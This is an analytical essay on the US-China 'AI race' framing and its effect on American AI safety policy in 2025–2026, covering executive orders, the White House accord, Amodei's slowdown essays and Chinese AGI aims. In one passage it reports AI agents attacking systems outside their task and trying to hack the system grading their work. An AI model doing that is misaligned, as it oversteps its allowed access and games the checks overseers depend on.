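Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, saying that safeguards of this kind threatened American leadership in technology. Sacks defended the repeal by pointing to R1, a powerful model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the same day. He said that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. The timing helped his argument, but R1 cannot have caused the repeal, because Republicans had promised it in their July 2024 platform. They complained there that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders that day. A Republican president would very probably have repealed the AI order even if China had no AI companies. Those that gained from the repeal included Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon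 and Meta, which each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. The speech came close to the full framing by combining a warning about autocracies with a call for fewer rules.

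The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, gives the race as the reason for almost everything it proposes. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations, on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. They include removing regulations, speeding up the construction of data centres, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government. Several of Trump's senior advisers on AI had come from companies that would benefit. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The plan also includes some safety measures, calling for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

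The administration's other decisions suggest that it did not take the framing literally, since a government that believed China might use AI to dominate the world would have had good reason to refuse it advanced chips. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) notes that, at about the time of the plan, the government angered Washington's national security experts by letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. Lawfare's *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order* discusses the government's later decision to allow exports of the more powerful H200 as well.

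The government did not choose its chip customers by political system either. UTS (2025), an Australian university's commentary on the rivalry, describes Trump's May 2025 trip to sign large AI chip deals with allies in the Middle East. The main buyers were Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies that ban political parties. A theory based on power and alliances would predict such sales to friendly autocracies.

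Some of Trump's officials saw the AI race more modestly, as a contest for customers. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that victory would mean that the world ran on American technology rather than Chinese. People who see the race this way have a commercial reason to dislike safety rules, but they lack the reason that most worries the critics, the belief that a few months' delay could end a country's freedom.

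### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the Senate held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Later that month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri reports that supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate nevertheless removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The White House tried again in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. In 2026 it sent Congress a proposed national framework that would override those laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). These efforts have large backers. Meta funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive says that a "patchwork" of state laws would help China surge ahead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund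 that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would let China gain "global AI superiority".

These companies would want a ban on state AI laws even without China, because complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive. American businesses in many industries have asked Congress to replace state laws with a single national one. The ban's failure also shows the limits of the framing. The president, the largest technology companies and the House leadership supported the ban, but almost no senators did. Lawfare's discussion describes a split between Republicans close to Silicon Valley and populists who distrust it, and fear of China did not unite the two groups.

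### The order Trump postponed and then signed

The clearest case of someone using the race to stop a safety measure came in May 2026. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited access to it. In response, the White House drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington for it.

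When Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). Sacks had called him that morning. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* summarises Politico's account, in which Sacks warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. The Washington Post reported that Zuckerberg and Musk had also called, though Musk denied it.

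There are at least four other explanations, and more than one may be true.

- **Trump dislikes regulation.** A source told Axios, for *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that this was the main reason, and called the order "just something doomers wanted", a doomer being someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Trump announced the postponement at an event about loosening a federal rule on refrigerants, so his taste for deregulation is not limited to industries in which China is racing.
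- **Companies feared what the order might become.** Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites a report that Sacks thought it would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.
- **Government departments disagreed.** The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing, and people in the industry could not see why the Treasury should lead the work on software flaws.
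- **The guests could not come.** Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives were unable to attend the ceremony.

People who used the framing also both supported and opposed the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly did too. He had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard, and he apparently saw American leadership as a reason to test models.

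The public was not demanding speed either. More than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just asked him to make testing compulsory. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. In securitisation theory, an audience has to accept that something is a threat, and in May 2026 that audience was Trump alone.

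Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after postponing it, and Sacks praised the final version. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The agencies would also now have to consult the secretary of commerce.

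America's position against China had not changed in those twelve days. If the race had been the real obstacle, the order should have remained unacceptable, unless the length of the review was the whole problem. At most, then, the framing delayed the order by twelve days and removed up to 60 days of government testing per model. The lost testing matters because it is two-thirds of the time officials would have had to find a dangerous fault. But ordinary bargaining with companies that wanted to release their products sooner would explain the shorter review just as well. Trump also talked about China without mentioning democracy.

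*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a major change from the administration's hands-off approach. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) points out that it rests on the same idea as Biden's order, that the government should see powerful models before the public does. The order still refers to "global AI dominance" and to not burdening innovation with regulation, but alarm about a new model apparently outweighed concern about the race.

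### The September accord

Trump's language did not soften over the summer. Asked in Ireland on September 13 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". Vladimir Putin made a similar claim in 2017, when he predicted that the leader in AI would rule the world, so the idea also appeals to leaders outside the United States and outside democracies. Congress did little to put safeguards in place. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

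*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), published on September 25, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of even Xi Jinping. Four days later Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being his administration's name for all AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and supervision by their boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that they promised protections against AI accessing computer systems without authorization, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

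The accord is some evidence against the claim that the framing reduces safety margins. The companies accepted more checks than they had a year earlier, even though the president was still talking about winning and backing a rapid expansion of data centres. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at about the same time, so the accord did not depend on a softer stance towards China.

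Critics can reply that the accord, which is voluntary, is weaker than it would have been without the framing. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The June order goes further by specifying that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises compulsory licensing or approval. Frazier and Rozenshtein had already written of the draft that voluntary measures were the most this administration would do. Secrecy makes even these measures hard to judge. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the White House in September to publish its framework for reviewing models.

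The framing may well have helped to keep the accord voluntary, but the administration was also cutting rules on refrigerants and would probably have preferred voluntary measures anyway. The European Union, which has binding rules for AI, is a poor comparison because it regulates many industries more strictly than the United States does and has fewer leading AI companies to protect. The accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

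### Competition among American companies

American AI companies would have reasons to hurry even if China did not exist, because they compete with each other. In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced a chatbot called Bard because it feared competition from the San Francisco company. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, Google lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, and its own employees mocked the launch as rushed.

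Something similar happened with Mythos. Anthropic limited the model to the government and a small group of companies that could use it to repair important software. OpenAI then built GPT-5.5, which Kahn describes as almost as capable, and offered it through a programme with looser limits. These abilities were therefore scarce only briefly, and customers who wanted them sooner than Anthropic would allow could go to another American company.

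A voluntary review has the same weakness. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. They also cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, so a 90-day delay could leave a careful developer far behind. In models of AI races, adding competitors can do more damage than adding hostility, and most of the leading competitors are American.

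The usual remedy for this kind of competition is a rule that binds everyone. If the law made all American developers test their models for 90 days, none of them would lose customers to a less careful American company. But Chinese companies would not have to wait, which was Sacks's point when he complained that Biden's order took no account of whether China would do the same. So even if the pressure on safety margins comes mainly from commerce, the framing can still do harm by making it harder for the government to relieve that pressure.

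It is difficult to say how much harder. Opponents of a compulsory test have other arguments, some of them good. The government's testing centre may not have the staff to examine every model, and officials who decide which companies get early access can favour their friends. But those objections concern how to design a rule, and the government could answer them by hiring testers and publishing its criteria. It could not answer the objection about China this way, because no American law can make Chinese companies wait. It would need a lead longer than the delay, good evidence that China was not racing, or an agreement under which both countries' companies waited.

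## Reactions to the September 2026 proposal to slow AI development

Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on September 12, 2026. He also warned against letting an autocracy get ahead, and he asked for both a longer lead over China and an agreement with it. If casting AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy undermines safety proposals, the effect should be visible in this case.

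### What Amodei proposed

Two developments had persuaded Amodei that AI was advancing too fast. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

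He did not ask for a halt. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models can teach them a great deal, so he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

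1. Each leading company gives a team of independent evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

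The framing is built into the plan, because a company's place in it depends on the political system it works under. The framing also limits how far anyone may slow down. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expected Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". If the projects survived those risks, he thought, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this view, democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead.

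If America's lead sets the length of the slowdown, a longer lead allows a longer slowdown, which explains why the plan came with tighter limits on chips. Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling, on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. According to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, he predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

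The proposal's timing is awkward. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but in May Anthropic had put the American lead at only several months. He feared a dangerous swarm within a year, but the chip limits would take effect over three to five years. By his own rule, American companies could at first slow down only briefly unless China slowed down too.

His contrast between careful Americans and careless Chinese is also shaky. The swarm that alarmed him came from an American company, and he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including his own.

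### The American response

Sam Altman replied the same day in a post that said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised that OpenAI, too, would admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk also responded favourably. Altman's promise about evaluators was the only commitment either of them made.

The next day in Ireland, Trump dismissed the idea with his remark about whoever wins AI. On September 14 he posted a series of messages calling AI risk a hoax and asking why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he also insisted on keeping the lead over China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump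 Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 15 that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said that AI labs should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports for both statements. Johnson was rejecting something Amodei had not proposed, since the essay ruled out a halt to training.

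Some commentators sided with Trump. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, wrote that the president's instincts about technology are quite often correct. Others had objections unrelated to China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not think the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

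### The Chinese response

Asked about the essay on September 14, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern it (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). In the remarks quoted, he criticised the essay's tone but did not reject slower development or outside evaluators.

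Global Times was much harsher. In an editorial on September 13 it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The paper also interviewed Chinese experts, who objected to different things:

- **The language.** Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, called Amodei's rhetoric "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile".
- **The chip limits.** Xiang also found the essay contradictory, because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead.
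- **Anthropic's commercial interests.** Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-source models, which are cheaper and improving quickly.
- **Any slowdown that the leader proposes.** Ma Jihua, another telecoms expert, told Qi that a country struggling to stay ahead naturally wants everyone else to slow down. "No company will actually slow down," he added.

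Days before the essay appeared, the FBI and two other American agencies said that Chinese developers were distilling American models on a large scale. China's commerce ministry called this groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on AI. Some accounts include the ministry among the essay's critics. Stan wrote that it had called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", but both Global Times and Castillo and Chan show that it was responding to the agencies' accusation.

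### Whether the framing gave opponents their argument

Amodei's opponents were already warning about China before his essay came out, and he agreed with the administration's existing view that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called such a lead America's "biggest risk" on AI in June. In July, AI workers and others signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One signatory wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (Eyes Above The Waves, 2026) that people were already calling cooperation impossible because of China. Just before Amodei's essay came out, Bessent said that if China won there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

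If Amodei hoped that this agreement would win over people worried about China, it did not win over Trump. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Trump portrayed the push for a slowdown as benefiting China, although Amodei wanted to deprive China of chips and preserve the American lead. Trump's objection evidently did not depend on what the essay said about China. He also thought that the danger was invented and that he could handle it himself, and either belief was reason enough to reject the plan.

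The framing did prevent Amodei from making one reply to Johnson. He had agreed that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, so he could not say that safety was worth falling behind for a while. He could argue only that the lead over China was long enough to give up some of it. Anyone who thought the lead was shorter could accept everything else in the essay and still oppose the slowdown.

In these remarks, the three politicians talked about China and winning but did not mention democracy. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" is a claim that the winner will dominate, and he could have said the same of an equally strong democratic rival. The episode is therefore better evidence about talk of a race than about casting that race as a contest between political systems.

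Amodei's essay counts against the broad claim that believing in the framing is enough to make someone careless. He has promoted the framing since 2024, when he proposed his entente strategy, yet he asked for more caution and committed his own company to outside scrutiny. However, the framing does make its believers' caution conditional, since Amodei would stop slowing down once the lead was gone, even if the safety work was unfinished.

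### Whether Beijing would otherwise have welcomed the plan

China has shown some signs of interest in AI safety. Castillo and Chan mention that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, and that Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI. But neither had offered to slow AI development.

The experts' complaints help separate the effect of Amodei's words from the effect of his policies. If Amodei had asked for the same chip limits without mentioning autocracy, Xiang could not have called his language hostile, but could still have called the plan contradictory. Xiao would still have been suspicious of Anthropic's commercial motives. Ma's objection concerns who is asking for the slowdown, so it would have applied even to a plan with no chip limits.

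The commerce ministry's earlier statement also suggests that the policies mattered more than the framing. American agencies had accused Chinese companies of taking American technology, an accusation that does not depend on China's political system. The ministry answered with the same charge of seeking dominance that Global Times and its experts soon made against the essay. Chinese leaders have also condemned American technology restrictions for years. Most likely, the chip limits alone would have led Chinese commentators to call the plan containment, and the framing gave them better material to quote.

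A smaller agreement later that month supports the same conclusion. On September 20 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept export controls out of the discussion. Trump and Xi agreed on the system within days. Bessent's remark about "no day after tomorrow" earlier that month did not prevent the agreement. But an alert system requires China to give up almost nothing, whereas a slowdown could take away its chance to catch up, so Beijing might tolerate harsh language when negotiating an alert system but not a slowdown.

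No one can know how a different essay would have been received in September. A version without the framing, or one without the chip limits, might have been received better, or Trump might have attacked it even more fiercely for ignoring China. Nearly all these reactions were also public statements made within four days. Global Times publishes for readers at home and abroad, and its editorials are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders say to each other about losing control of AI. The timing of the American statements can show that opponents did not get their argument from Amodei, but the episode cannot show how much years of such talk had already shaped their beliefs.

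### A lead to spend, and a rival asked to stay behind

Amodei argued in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that a country can use part of its lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner had also argued. Export controls suit this plan because they lengthen the lead by slowing the rival, without requiring American companies to go faster. This is a reasonable answer to critics who say that seeking a long lead means racing.

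The proposal does not explain why China would take part. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that each country wants to make sure the other cannot cut off its technology. If Washington asks China to cooperate on safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" China would be agreeing to slow down while in second place and under restrictions meant to keep it there. Washington could offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections or limits on training, but Amodei wants to keep the restrictions, which removes the most obvious concession the United States could offer.

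Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he shares the worry that a large American lead could provoke China to act, perhaps against Taiwan, before it is too late. He also doubts that a lead in AI models would bring military domination, because drones require factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers as well as software.

China might still have reasons to join. An AI that escaped human control could harm China wherever it was built, and a country that cannot get enough chips to win has less to lose by agreeing to slow down. But China would benefit from the plan's second step without promising anything, since slower American companies would be easier to catch. Beijing could therefore wait, which is the outcome Johnson warned about. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow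 down, according to a Reuters report that Qi cites.

### The proposal since September

The first step has gone furthest. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord of September 29 recommended similar measures to other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes this with approval. The administration had called the warnings a hoax, but about two weeks later it endorsed part of Amodei's plan, though only as a voluntary measure.

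Coordination with China has progressed much less. In September Trump still said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In early October Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable, as International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported. The dialogue he outlined in November covers model testing and incident reporting but includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

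On November 30, Amodei published his second essay, outlining American legislation. He proposed risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He still rejected a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and still wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backed three bills on chips and answered worries about China by saying that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

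Anthropic also took two voluntary steps, a 14-day trial waiting period and a six-week delay to a training run. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated their effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI took over more of its research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The delayed training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation by about two months.

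Even two months is less than the several-month lead Anthropic claimed in May. By Amodei's rule, American companies could therefore slow down considerably more than they have without letting China overtake them. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its American competitors, which is a reason for legislation but has little to do with China.

The rule would matter much more if Lifland is right about how long safety will take. He thinks making the risk very small requires a slowdown of many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would therefore reverse the order of Amodei's steps. The United States would pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as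 slowly as it could without losing.

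## Whether China is racing, and what it has reacted to

Amodei and the American politicians who rejected his slowdown all spoke as though China were racing to build the most powerful AI. Critics who call such talk a self-fulfilling prophecy have to show that China's leaders were less committed to a race than Americans said, and that American talk then made them more committed.

China competes with the United States in AI, as it does in cars and phones. Aschenbrenner and Amodei described a narrower race, to reach AGI first in the belief that the winner will dominate. Evidence of ordinary competition does not show that China has joined that race. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's "Winning the Race" plan, seems to recognize the difference. Five months after the plan came out, he thanked God that China's government did not strike him as "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that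 AGI is coming and will change everything (quoted in Qian, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*).

### What the government has planned

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its AI strategy most fully in the AI+ Initiative of August 2025. The initiative aims to get factories, laboratories, schools and government offices to use AI, and, as Transformer points out, its text never mentions AGI or superintelligence. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the goal as spreading AI through 90% of the economy by 2030 and lists the domestic problems motivating it, including a population that has shrunk for four straight years and youth unemployment of 19%.

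Several analysts of Chinese policy think the text reflects China's actual aims. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to boost many industries and are not aiming for AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks this approach suits a country with strong manufacturing, plenty of industrial data and few advanced chips.

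*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, makes the opposing case. It treats adoption and AGI research as two parts of one strategy, because adoption pays for the research and keeps the public content. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that AI would help China take the initiative in global technological competition, and in April 2025 he urged it to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Local governments have gone further. Beijing's city government helped set up an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it issued measures for reaching AGI that included pooling computing power from several cloud providers.

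The local programmes are good evidence, because they gave money and a mandate to scientists who say they are trying to build human-level intelligence. Jamestown's reading of national documents is weaker. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Jamestown treats almost any official enthusiasm for AI agents or large models as a commitment to AGI. It quotes the term from the 2017 plan as proof of early interest, but later writes that national policy of that period avoided the term.

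The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is stronger evidence that China is pursuing AGI. It mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. Qian argues that this must mean AGI in something like the American sense, because the next sentence lists "general-purpose large models" separately. But Qian also calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "Explore" is a cautious verb, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

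A government that wanted to reach AGI first would probably gather its scarce chips in one place, but Transformer found no concerted effort by China to do this. The Five-Year Plan gives the central government more say over where data centres go, but DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan explains this as a way to stop local officials from wasting money on unneeded data centres.

### What the companies are after

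Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. In September 2025 Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors at a closed meeting that his company had one main aim, AGI, and that everything else was a by-product. A transcript leaked in July, and *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) covered it in English. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript. According to *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026), a Chinese newspaper obtained a record of the meeting and checked the record with an institution involved in the investment.

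Liang's plan resembles those of the American laboratories. A summary, 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), lists its stages in order as agents, models that keep learning while they work, AI that improves itself and helps people build better AI, and robots. Another account of the transcript, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), reports that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, which Liang estimated was a twentieth of what his American competitors had.

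The Chinese state has invested in DeepSeek, a company whose main goal is AGI. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June, and *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) lists a national AI industry fund among the investors. The state invested alongside Tencent and a battery maker, and it was not the largest investor. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan.

In these accounts, Liang does not talk like someone who thinks his country's survival depends on a few months. He wants to cut the American lead to six months or even three, but he also told investors that his staff seldom work overtime because research needs a relaxed atmosphere.

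Other companies are moving the same way. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". He suspects that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu's remark is an obvious exception. Some laboratories do this kind of work without using the American vocabulary. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this as agent research that served the AI+ targets.

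Qian concludes that official mentions of AGI are a poor measure of how hard China is pushing. That weakens both Transformer's point about what the AI+ text leaves out and Jamestown's point about what other documents contain. Qian's argument also suggests a reason for speeding up that is unrelated to fear of the United States, since any software company that can automate its own programming will want to do so.

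By September 2026, after interviewing a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) judged that the old certainty that China was not interested in AGI was weakening. One of the experts, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, described himself as an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe. He said that they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and then use the results. If he is right, Chinese companies may take few safety precautions because they expect to rely on American work, and less confrontational American rhetoric would not change that.

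### Money, chips and the size of the gap

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

Low spending by Chinese AI companies may not mean that China isn't racing, because the companies have less capital and American export controls stop them from buying the best chips. Liang said that only a lack of resources kept DeepSeek from training bigger models. The government's choices are better evidence. Phenomenal World reports that Xi tried to cool investment in AI in 2025 because officials feared a glut and a price war like the one among electric car makers. A leader who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world would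 be unlikely to worry about building too many data centres.

The state has been much more single-minded about chips. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make nearly everything in the supply chain at home, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American controls. The government supports companies that make the machines for etching and printing chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced printing machine, though commercial use is probably years away. China would need such an industry for its phones, cars and missiles even if it were not racing for AGI, which would also require one.

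The same goes for military AI. Chan writes that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel's report for the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the United States and China both see AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage. Drones and targeting systems can make a rival dangerous without AGI, so this is better evidence that the rivalry is real than that China is racing to build superintelligence.

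Estimates of how far behind China is vary widely. In October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in test performance at around 3%, which isn't directly comparable with estimates of the lag in months. In September, VandeHei put the lag at about half a year. Earlier in the year, Graylin estimated it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Liang told his investors in May that China was 12 to 18 months behind. He is well placed to know, but he was asking for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress what he lacked.

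A country can be close behind without racing in Aschenbrenner's sense, because followers can learn from published research, train on a leader's outputs and avoid its mistakes. Still, China's companies are close enough that their intentions matter in practice to the United States.

So the first half of the prophecy claim holds better for China's government than for its companies. When Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", the Chinese government's published plan was to lead in AI generally. Even in 2026, the project that best fits his description is a chip project. But several of the leading Chinese companies now want AGI, and the state is helping to fund at least one of them.

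### What each Chinese step followed

The second half of the claim is that American talk drew China into a race. If that is true, China's main steps should have come after the talk and resembled what Americans were talking about.

| Chinese step | What came shortly before | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2014: a plan to lead in every major part of the chip industry by 2030 | Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying | Chinese aims, perhaps sharpened by American deeds |
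| July 2017: a plan to lead in AI by 2030 | AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go | Chinese aims and a foreign technical success |
| From about 2019: a much faster drive for home-made chips | American restrictions on Huawei, then the controls of 2022 and 2023 | American deeds, on top of Chinese aims |
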